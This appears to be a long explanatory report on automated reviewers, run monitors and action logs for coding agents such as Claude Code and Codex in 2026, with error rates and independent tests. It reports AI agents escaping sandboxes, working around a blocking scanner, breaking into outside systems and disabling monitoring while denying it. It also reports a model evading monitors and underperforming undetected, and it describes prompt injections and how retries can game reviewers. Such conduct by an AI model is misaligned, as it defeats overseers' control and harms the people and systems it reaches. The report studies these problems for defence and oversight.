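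| | User Alignment Critic | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | The user's goal and metadata about the action | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool results |
| Which actions reach it | Every action the agent proposes | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, new subagents and file changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and tool calls that need approval |
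| What happens after a refusal | The planner receives feedback and plans again | The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way | The agent receives the reason and must find a safer way or ask the user |
| When a person is called | After repeated failures, if the planner returns control | After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, when Codex stops |

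### What the reviewer reads

Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the reviewer because they could persuade it to allow a bad action, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. It withholds tool results because they can contain prompt injections. For example, a file might tell the agent to send its passwords to a website "for validation". The reviewer doesn't see the file, but it can see that the agent is trying to send passwords to a website and that the user's messages didn't ask for this.

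Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs on its collection of overeager actions. The reviewer did worse when it could also read the agent's messages and the tool results. With the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The chosen combination leaves out tool results, so if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

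OpenAI accepted the opposite risk by letting its reviewer read tool results, though not the agent's hidden reasoning. The output of an earlier command could therefore show the reviewer that a colleague had created the twelve branches, but hostile text in tool results can also reach it. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and automated attackers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, but they don't say whether tool results were responsible.

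By August 2026, Anthropic had given its reviewer more context without including the agent's account of events. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the reviewer now sees which changes are unsaved. Before an upload, the system checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. An upload that is routine in a team's private repository can be a serious leak in a public one, and the command alone may not show whether the repository is public.

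### Checks on delegated work

A coding agent can give part of a task to a subagent, a separate model run with its own prompt. This creates a problem for a reviewer that relies on the user's messages, because the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message in the subagent's transcript. If the main agent writes "delete these twelve branches from the server", the deletion looks authorised to a reviewer that reads only that transcript. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar weakness between agents running CaMeL.

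Anthropic therefore runs the reviewer when the main agent delegates the work. The reviewer still has the user's actual messages then, which show that the agent chose the deletion itself. It also reviews the subagent's full history when the subagent returns its results, because an injection may have redirected the subagent while it worked. This later check can only attach a warning to the results, after the subagent has already acted.

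### Refusals that let the agent continue

Herd had not specified what should happen after a reviewer blocks an action. In both Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, the agent receives the reason for the block, which helps it find an acceptable method, and an instruction not to reach the same result by other means. Both systems also count refusals and stop the agent if they continue.

The agent therefore usually needs only one retry after a mistaken refusal. At OpenAI, Codex finds an acceptable solution by itself after more than half of the reviewer's refusals. However, each refusal also gives the agent information about what the reviewer rejects. OpenAI watches for attempts to game the reviewer but has not published how often they occur.

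A person can also overrule the reviewer. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the approval doesn't cover similar actions later. The reviewer still checks the retry. It sees the user's approval but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Anthropic added a similar category, "hard denies", for actions such as sending code or secrets to outside services. To run one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or type the command herself.

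### Error rates published by the vendors

Anthropic published these results for the March version of auto mode:

| Test set | What it measures | Fast filter alone | With the reasoning stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

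The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but the reviewer then misses more than twice as many overeager actions. Anthropic accepted this trade-off because a reviewer that wrongly blocked one action in twelve would interrupt nearly every task. The design also saves money because the model writes out its reasoning only for actions the fast filter flags.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the agent overwrites the history of the shared code. The reviewer detects the overwriting but treats the user's request as permission for it. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

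The 17% figure is nine misses in 52 actions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out actions that nobody noticed, because all 52 come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Anthropic tuned the fast filter on the same set, so the filter's result may look better than it would on new cases.

Even so, these 52 actions are valuable evidence because they are mistakes an agent really made, reviewed by a model from the same company, so they can reveal blind spots the two share. The reviewer missed them three times as often as it missed the synthetic leaks. Leaks may be easier to recognise, but the gap is a reason for caution about any error rate based only on invented cases.

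OpenAI's main safety results come from synthetic cases, because its ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three serious categories. When deletion and data tampering are included, the injection figure falls to 90.2%, although OpenAI considers most of the additional misses too minor to block. On a benchmark of whole runs, Auto-review refused at least one action in 96.1% of runs, but this is an easier test because the reviewer gets several chances in each run. Auto-review's 90.3% is not directly comparable with auto mode's 83%, which was measured on real cases.

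On real traffic from March 2026, OpenAI found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of user-approved requests to go beyond the sandbox. People approve commands readily, so Auto-review may have been right to refuse some of the other 0.9%.

Trębacz and colleagues also give a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals Codex continued in a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. If a person had reviewed every request instead, they would have been interrupted 720 times rather than three. OpenAI cautions that these proportions depend on the work and on how the sandbox is set up.

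### How many of the blocked actions are dangerous

Nobody has published a reliable rate of dangerous actions in ordinary coding, so suppose that 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous. With auto mode's March figures, the reviewer would block

0.83 × 10 ≈ 8

of the dangerous actions and

0.004 × 9,990 ≈ 40

of the harmless ones. About one block in six would be correct, and roughly two dangerous actions would get through. The fast filter alone would catch about nine dangerous actions and block 849 harmless ones, so the reasoning stage avoids some 800 false alarms at the price of one more miss.

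The result depends heavily on the assumed rate:

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct | Dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% | 17 |

If the scaffold asked a person about every block, they would see five harmless actions for each dangerous one in the middle row, and could soon start approving everything by habit. The ratio matters much less when the agent handles the refusals itself, because forty retries do little harm compared with eight people losing their work.

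At a false positive rate of 0.4%, the chance of at least one false block in forty harmless actions is about 15% (1 − 0.996⁴⁰), compared with 87% in the earlier example. Gusto, a software company and Anthropic customer, reported a refusal in about 10% of its sessions. That is in the same range, though Gusto's figure includes correct refusals and its sessions may be shorter or longer than forty actions.

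### Tests that Anthropic commissioned or ran later

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, spent two weeks in 2026 inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used a set of successful attacks to improve auto mode, and Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen attacks, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

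The attacks were unseen, so this is good evidence that the improvement carries over to new cases. It is weaker evidence of the miss rate in normal use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the rate for real traffic.

Trajectory Labs, also commissioned by Anthropic, tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026:

| Agent and mode | Successful attacks |
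|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models in bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly all of these attacks without auto mode, as the second row shows, so the test can't show how much auto mode's checks contribute, although Anthropic presented the zero as a success for auto mode. The test gives clearer evidence for OpenAI's design, because moving from full access to Auto-review, which also restores the sandbox, cut successful attacks by about 69%.

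The comparison between the companies is less reliable. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection instead of the protected ones that the companies supply. The attackers had optimised the scenarios against an older Claude model, which should if anything have made the test harder for Claude. But OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results in August, so the 5.83% figure is for an older version.

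The seventy-two scenarios also leave many attacks untested. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that in August 2026 Johann Rehberger published an attack not among them, which succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of five runs, depending on the version.

Auto mode also did better than manual approval, judging by the flagged sessions from real projects. The gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic examined, but users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

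### Independent tests

The least favourable results come from researchers who did not help build auto mode. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested it within two weeks of its launch. They wrote 128 requests about managing software systems, in which the user's aim is clear but the target, the scope or the risk is not. "Clean up old branches" would fit this description. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared each with what the user had authorised.

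Auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous actions, partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the reviewer. When agents lacked the usual command for a clean-up, they often achieved the same result by editing a file. Of the 160 actions it checked, the reviewer allowed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they made every request ambiguous. Their result suggests that when most requests are vague, the reviewer will usually make the mistake Anthropic found in its own misses, which was to treat a vague request as consent. Auto mode's measured miss rate has ranged from about 6% on synthetic leaks to 81% here, with 11% in the experiment with paid testers, so a single figure is hard to interpret without knowing the test set. Anthropic has also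 changed the reviewer since April.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated a different weakness, which is that a command can start a program whose contents the reviewer never sees. In one task, the user asks the agent to run a database migration, and the project's migration command also deletes three tables. Auto mode approved the command because it was exactly what the user had requested.

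The researchers built 102 tasks of this kind, each paired with a harmless task that has the same request and command. In auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% on a broader benchmark of 682 tasks. These results reflect auto mode's design more than the product people use, because the researchers ran it with a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer.

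They also proposed a rival, Caper, which runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace. A reviewer then reads a short report of what the command changed, and the scaffold either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced the built-in reviewer inside Claude Code, with the same models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden dangers and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the broader benchmark.

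A further test showed that the report was the reason. A reviewer with the full conversation blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without the report and 1.0% with it. The dangerous command and its twin look identical until they run, so stricter instructions couldn't have achieved this. But Caper can't undo effects outside its copy, so it closes the network during the trial. For the branches on the server, its report would show only an attempted connection. A program could also behave well in the trial and badly later, and Wu and colleagues didn't test against attackers who adapt to Caper. Most of the harms in their benchmarks would never reach Codex's reviewer, because they happen inside the workspace that Codex's sandbox lets the agent change.

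Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measured how much unnecessary access a safeguard leaves open. For each AgentDojo task they generated tool calls that the task didn't need and asked the safeguard about them, whether or not an agent would ever propose them. They weighted each call by its potential harm, from 1 for an unneeded read to 27 for an irreversible payment, and calculated

leakage = (weight of unneeded calls allowed) ÷ (weight of all unneeded calls).

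Suppose there are nine unneeded reads and one unneeded payment, with a total weight of 36. A safeguard that allows the reads and blocks the payment has a leakage of 9/36, or 25%. One that blocks the reads and allows the payment has a leakage of 27/36, or 75%.

Auto mode's leakage was 30%, while four research systems, including Progent and CaMeL, ranged from 8% to 13%. But auto mode lowered the share of completed tasks by only 3.4 percentage points, compared with 21.6 points for CaMeL with the same model. Progent did better than auto mode on both measures, with a leakage of about 10% and no loss of completed tasks in its best configuration.

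That doesn't show which is better for coding, because AgentDojo's tasks involve banking, travel and office work, where it is easier to say in advance what a request needs. Also, auto mode could be scored only on calls its agent agreed to make, so it was scored on fewer calls than the others.

### Judging authorisation instead of plans

Herd's 2023 reviewer was meant to judge whole plans, whereas the reviewers that companies released mostly check whether the user authorised a single action. The Critic comes a little closer to Herd's idea by checking whether an action serves the user's goal, and Auto-review also assesses the likely damage. None of them checks whether there is a better way to do the task.

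The narrower question is easier to answer, and asking it works well when an agent exceeds a clear request. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The reviewer needed only to compare the request with the action. That comparison is far from enough when the user has unknowingly authorised something harmful, as in the database migration. The user's words also strongly influence auto mode, which allowed every proposed call that Sharma and colleagues tried putting in the user's message.

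Anthropic and OpenAI built their reviewers mainly to replace approval prompts that interrupted users or led them to turn the checks off. This motive also differed from the one Herd expected, which was to make plans more effective. A reviewer that replaces approval prompts succeeds commercially when it lets agents work for longer, so its developer has a reason to keep false alarms low even if some dangerous actions get through.

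Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. They also recommend other kinds of monitoring, including reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Anthropic's reviewer doesn't use that reasoning, so disguising it wouldn't help a model get approval for an action that itself breaks a rule. Either reviewer could still miss a harmful result reached through a series of permitted actions, and detecting it requires a check that follows the whole run.

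## 2026: monitoring whole runs and keeping action logs

A run can go wrong even when every action in it deserves approval. Suppose that in the morning a developer asks her agent to free up space on her laptop. It deletes her local copies of twelve old branches, which is harmless because the server still has them. In the afternoon she asks it to clean up the server, and it deletes the same twelve branches there. Together the deletions destroy the work. A reviewer that compares each action with her request would allow both, because she authorised both. Auto mode's reviewer can read earlier tool calls, so it might detect the problem, unless compaction has removed the morning's deletions from the transcript.

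Small risks also add up over a long run. Suppose a reviewer allows any action with less than a 1% chance of serious harm, and each of the agent's actions has a 0.5% chance. The reviewer would allow every action, but the chance of at least one serious harm would be 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%, over 40 actions, and 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%, over 500.

An agent that keeps trying is more likely to get a forbidden action past a reviewer. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of real overeager actions in its March test. If an agent tried ten different ways to reach the same forbidden result and the reviewer's errors were independent, the chance of at least one attempt getting through would be 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. Claude Code and Codex limit this risk by stopping after repeated refusals. A monitor that reads the whole run has an advantage because ten attempts at the same result are much stronger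 evidence of trouble than one.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026 OpenAI described its internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions said to post them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, where earlier models had given up.

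OpenAI quickly closed the public posting, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries cite it. A monitor that detected the model testing the limits of its sandbox might have had most of an hour to stop the model before the result became public.

In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When an automated scanner blocked its first attempt, the model worked around the scanner and said so in both its comments to the user and its reasoning. A monitor could have detected this just by reading the text, which is much easier than inferring the model's purpose from its commands.

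OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this model to remember them better. The new monitor reads the trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. It can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether the work should continue, so it adds another approval gate. Users should see far fewer of these alerts than ordinary permission prompts, and OpenAI gave them a better view of the session. It hasn't published how often users dismiss a correct alert.

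To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more misaligned actions" and that the ones they missed were all of low severity, but it didn't give the catch rate or the number of tasks. The model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in each replay, so a run in which the safeguards caught nothing might mean only that the model behaved better that time.

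The severity ratings also deserve some caution. In one of the missed cases, the model unnecessarily started a second copy of Codex in bypass mode. In another, without good reason, it logged in to the same employee's other machines and tried to log in to colleagues' machines. In a third, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had the power to stop. The command did no harm because it timed out, which was largely luck, so a rating based on the outcome is a poor guide to what the same action would do next time.

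OpenAI restored limited access after the test and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It had made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and was still adjusting them to interrupt people less often.

### Extending the monitors to most runs

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had already been monitoring its internal coding agents and long-running sessions. It had focused on the activities it considered riskiest, which were internal use of its most advanced models and those models' main training runs, and had not monitored every run that used tools.

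In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had no monitors for misaligned behaviour running on those evaluations, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

In August OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations involving tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the next model, GPT-6 Astra, monitoring covered every use of tools. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour even if both time limits are met.

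OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models, though the amount varied a lot between tasks. This is a substantial overhead, whereas Herd expected only a small one from reviewing plans.

In October OpenAI set out a fuller version in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI describe the four layers, which start with a cheap check and use more computing as suspicion grows:

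| Layer | What it examines | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | First, on most monitored traffic |
| Model-based reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use | On whatever the probes flag, and on a random 5% of the rest |
| Investigating agent | The agent's available history, with the option of running code to check evidence | When the reviewer flags something |
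| Automated investigation | The transcript alongside network records and other data | On sensitive work, before deciding whether to alert a person |

OpenAI sends internal Codex traffic and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs straight to the model-based reviewer. In these cases, the reviewer reads the run at the end of each turn and whenever the agent compacts its context, which can drop instructions. OpenAI is also moving towards a maximum of 30 minutes between checks. Unlike the reviewers in auto mode and Codex, this one doesn't hold up actions while it decides, so they have usually already happened by the time it reads about them.

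The random 5% guards against blind spots in the probes, since OpenAI is still studying whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Suppose the probes never notice one kind. If it occurs in n separate runs and each run has a 5% chance of selection, the chance that the reviewer sees at least one is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

The chance that the sample includes at least one affected run passes 50% when there are 14 such runs and 90% when there are 45. The sample can therefore reveal a recurring problem, but it will probably miss a single serious event. If the reviewer finds three cases in the sample, OpenAI can estimate that the traffic the probes let through contained about sixty.

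A separate pair of investigators monitors for different purposes. The security investigator looks for events that require someone to step in, such as a sandbox escape, while the alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers should study, even if nobody needs to stop it.

### From an alert to a stopped run

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reported that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have left time to intervene. But OpenAI built this version knowing what had happened in July, and Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation of the replay.

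A real incident on 20 September gives better evidence. An agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post when it reached a public chatbot from an environment that should have been cut off from the internet. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the monitors flagged it about 15 minutes later, and a person began looking at it three minutes after that. The run still continued until about two and a half hours had passed, and OpenAI revised its procedures for intervening.

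Detection was therefore much faster than the response. Even with that delay, a response would have come in time in the Hugging Face case, where the agents took more than a day to reach their target. These monitors suit harms that build up over hours, but a quick, irreversible action such as the branch deletion still needs a check beforehand.

OpenAI also found earlier cases in which agents had reached outside services and the monitors had underrated their severity. In some of them, the system had treated the agent's failure to get the information it wanted as evidence that its requests hadn't left the isolated environment, when they had. The July replay raised a similar problem with the command that timed out.

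By November OpenAI had shortened the time needed to stop a run. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that research runs now stop automatically if the monitors detect internet access, and that staff can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

In an external pilot review of OpenAI's monitors, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this when The Straits Times published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) in October. In November, OpenAI announced a longer arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will assess its models'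 alignment and its monitoring systems.

### What an action log must hold

A monitor can work without storing what it reads. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares live monitoring to a chat filter that deletes harmful messages without storing conversations. A live monitor has to act immediately, so it works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on sending out passwords. A log lets an investigator return to a run weeks later with a question nobody had thought of at the time.

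Ordinary security logs record that a program started, a file changed or a machine tried to open a connection, which is only part of what that investigator needs. OpenAI found that its security staff still had to work out why Codex had done something and what the user had wanted. Codex can therefore export its own records of the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the network connections it allowed or refused.

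For the branches, a useful entry might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Sample entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 15:42:07 UTC | Had a colleague changed any of the branches just before? |
| Identity | Coding agent, session 318, using the developer's account on her laptop; model and scaffold versions | Did she do this, or did her agent? |
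| Instruction | "Clean up old branches", with the rest of her messages and the project's standing instructions | What had she asked for? |
| Action | The full command, with the server and all twelve branch names | What exactly did the agent try to do? |
| Approver | Automated reviewer, "allow", with its version and reason; no person asked | Who or what let it through? |
| Result | Twelve branches deleted, with the identifier of the last saved version of each | Did it work, and can anyone repair it? |
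| Protection | A fingerprint linking this entry to the one before | Has anyone changed the record? |

The result field needs more than the command's output. When Git deletes branches from a server, it normally prints only their names. Someone who also has the identifier of a branch's last version may be able to restore the branch, if the server hasn't yet discarded the data. Developers therefore have to design the scaffold to look up those identifiers before it runs the command.

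The approver field must distinguish between a person, a model and a rule. If the developer once clicked "don't ask again" for Git commands, someone reading only "approved" in the log would think she had looked at this deletion, when she had made the decision weeks earlier about something else. The entry should name the rule and its date. If a model reviewer allowed the action, the entry should also include the reviewer's version, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep changing theirs.

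Identifying who took an action is hard because the agent usually works through the user's own account. The server's log would then show that the developer deleted the branches, even if the agent did it. Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers that link an action to a particular agent and to the people and companies responsible for it. They also warned that agents can create further agents, and that a user can start a new agent with an old one's memory. Investigators may therefore have to combine several logs to follow one piece of work.

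The protection field relies on a standard technique from cryptography. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. The software calculates each entry's fingerprint from its content and the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁).

If somebody alters entry 40, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. A copy of the latest fingerprint, stored where the agent can't overwrite it, is enough to expose the change. The method can't reveal an entry that the scaffold never wrote. It also offers little protection if the agent can rewrite both the whole chain and the only stored copy of the latest fingerprint.

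Two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026 show why an agent shouldn't control its own record. One agent switched off automatic alerts to an OpenAI team, and a few days later another removed a monitoring system and told employees it hadn't, according to The Geek's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI дважды отключили системы контроля в октябре* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. OpenAI said both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but took standard coding instructions as permission to weaken them. Auto mode's reviewer made a similar mistake with vague requests. A log that includes the standing instructions would help an investigator find the wording that an agent misread.

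### Reading the records, and paying for them

A log can help prevent harm only if someone reads it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. Mediafax reports that OpenAI identified the incident only on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing its models' activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September, after another 30 days. The Australian authorities said that the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data.

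The late review was still useful. The Straits Times reported that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident also relied on records to learn how the agents had coordinated and which systems they had entered. OpenAI later used those records for its replay.

Reading action logs usually costs more than storing them. Suppose a company has 1,000 developers, each with an agent that takes 100 actions a day. At 10 kilobytes an entry, the log grows by about a gigabyte a day, which costs very little to store. If a person spent ten seconds on each of the 100,000 entries, reading them would take 278 hours a day, the full-time work of about 35 people. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents can automatically produce detailed records of their own activity, but work too fast and at too large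 a scale for traditional monitoring.

Companies therefore have models do most of the reading. At OpenAI, an alert from ordinary security software can trigger a triage agent, which reads the original request, the approvals, the results and any network blocks in the Codex logs. The security team uses its analysis to decide whether the event was expected behaviour, a harmless mistake or something serious. People then need to review only a few cases, but they again depend on a model to identify the right ones. The triage agent also starts from an alert, so it may never examine an action that the security software doesn't flag.

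The privacy risk is harder to reduce. A useful log contains what the user typed and what the agent read, which may include customers' details, private messages or passwords. Chan and colleagues point out that if agents do much of a person's work, information about the agents is nearly the same as information about the person. Employers and governments could use this information for surveillance, and European data protection law may treat the logs as personal data.

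Some business customers therefore ask their suppliers not to keep logs. Chan and colleagues found in 2024 that cloud companies offered such terms while still monitoring for abuse, and that Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. A company with a 72-hour limit would have deleted the record of an incident like the Australian one more than seven weeks before anyone looked for it. But a company that keeps everything for years has many more secrets to protect.

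Chan and colleagues suggest matching the detail of the log to the risk of the work, and restricting who can see what. A company might let managers see totals, give its security staff records without names, and reveal a user's identity and full messages only when an investigator shows a good reason. For a coding agent, the company could record every outside action in full but only summarise the files the agent reads. That would be enough to investigate the branch deletion, but might not be enough for a prompt injection, because the text that redirected the agent would be in a file that was only summarised.

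### Astra's less readable reasoning

In OpenAI's July account, the model that worked round the scanner wrote down what it was doing. Monitors work much better when models do this. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without being detected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

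OpenAI cautions against overinterpreting these findings. They come mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so they show an ability rather than an inclination. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra uses steganography, hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text, which researchers had worried about in 2023. It therefore thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, because a model that must work through a hard problem in writing has less opportunity to conceal what it is doing.

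OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. But flags can fall because the model behaves better or because the monitor misses more. As an invented example, suppose Sol misbehaves in 100 runs and the monitor catches 80% of them, while Astra misbehaves in 80 runs and the monitor catches half. Flags would fall by half, from 80 to 40, although misbehaviour fell by only a fifth. OpenAI does have other tests in which Astra kept within its limits better than Sol, and flags for visible actions, such as deleting a database, should depend less on what the model writes. Even so, a developer can't take a falling number of flags as proof of better alignment while monitorability is also falling.

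According to The Stack, Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that monitoring of written reasoning "has no good substitute now" and that the decline worried him deeply. Activation probes are an obvious candidate to replace it because they don't rely on what a model writes, but OpenAI hasn't yet established how well they detect unfamiliar misbehaviour. A monitor can also work from actions alone, but it then loses the early warning that reasoning sometimes provides.

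Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that runs information through the same layers of the network repeatedly. This lets a model do more of its work between one written word and the next. Several experts told Fortune they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all. They said it didn't necessarily make Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

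OpenAI has meanwhile emphasized monitoring more. It extended its monitors to all tool use by Astra's outside customers, which takes considerable computing power. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the monitors covered most internal and external uses of its most advanced models, including every internal use that involved tools. The company described them as one of several layers of protection and said it also tests monitorability during training and before release.

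### Safety cases before large training runs

A developer could use evidence from monitors and logs to decide whether a training run should continue. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any company continues reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. The term comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

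In a safety case, a developer must state a claim and show why the evidence supports it. The claim might be that staff would stop an escaping agent before it could reach an outside system. To support it, the developer would need to know how often the monitors miss escapes, how long alerts take and how long staff take to stop a run. The September incident would support the claim on detection and alert time, but count against it on how long staff take to stop a run. OpenAI's proposed guidelines would require much of this information because they cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

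OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities can appear at each stage of a model's development and make a safety argument less certain than one for an aircraft. By November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Any developer that writes its own case can choose favourable tests, so a case would be more credible if METR or another outside assessor could check the underlying logs.

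On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards that would require companies to show adequate safeguards before their models passed agreed levels of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want the criteria for the first level to focus on monitorability, because OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Under such standards, a decline like Astra's could be grounds for holding a model back. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the standards.

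## Which products and companies use these mechanisms by late 2026

By November 2026, the main coding and browser agents each came with several of these checks. They differed mostly in which checks ran by default. In the table, a date after an agent's name shows when its developer documented the settings. The entry for n8n, an open-source platform on which businesses build agents for office work, relies instead on *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

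| Agent and date | On by default | Available as a setting | Who can switch checks off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | Reviewer, in the terminal and the VS Code editor; approval gate for a few actions and after repeated refusals; action log on the user's machine | Approval of most actions; permission rules; sandbox for shell commands; log export | The user, apart from rules an administrator has set; administrators can also block auto mode or bypass mode |
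| Codex, May 2026 | Sandbox with the network closed; approval gate at its boundary | Reviewer; permission rules; log export | The user, by choosing full access, unless an administrator forbids it |
| Gemini in Chrome, December 2025 | Reviewer; limits on where the agent can act; approval gate for sensitive sites, sign-ins and consequential steps; visible log of steps | None described | Google describes no off switch, but the user can pause a task or take it over |
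| Copilot CLI, June 2026 | Approval gate | Limited or full permissions in autopilot | The user, unless an enterprise administrator blocks bypass mode |
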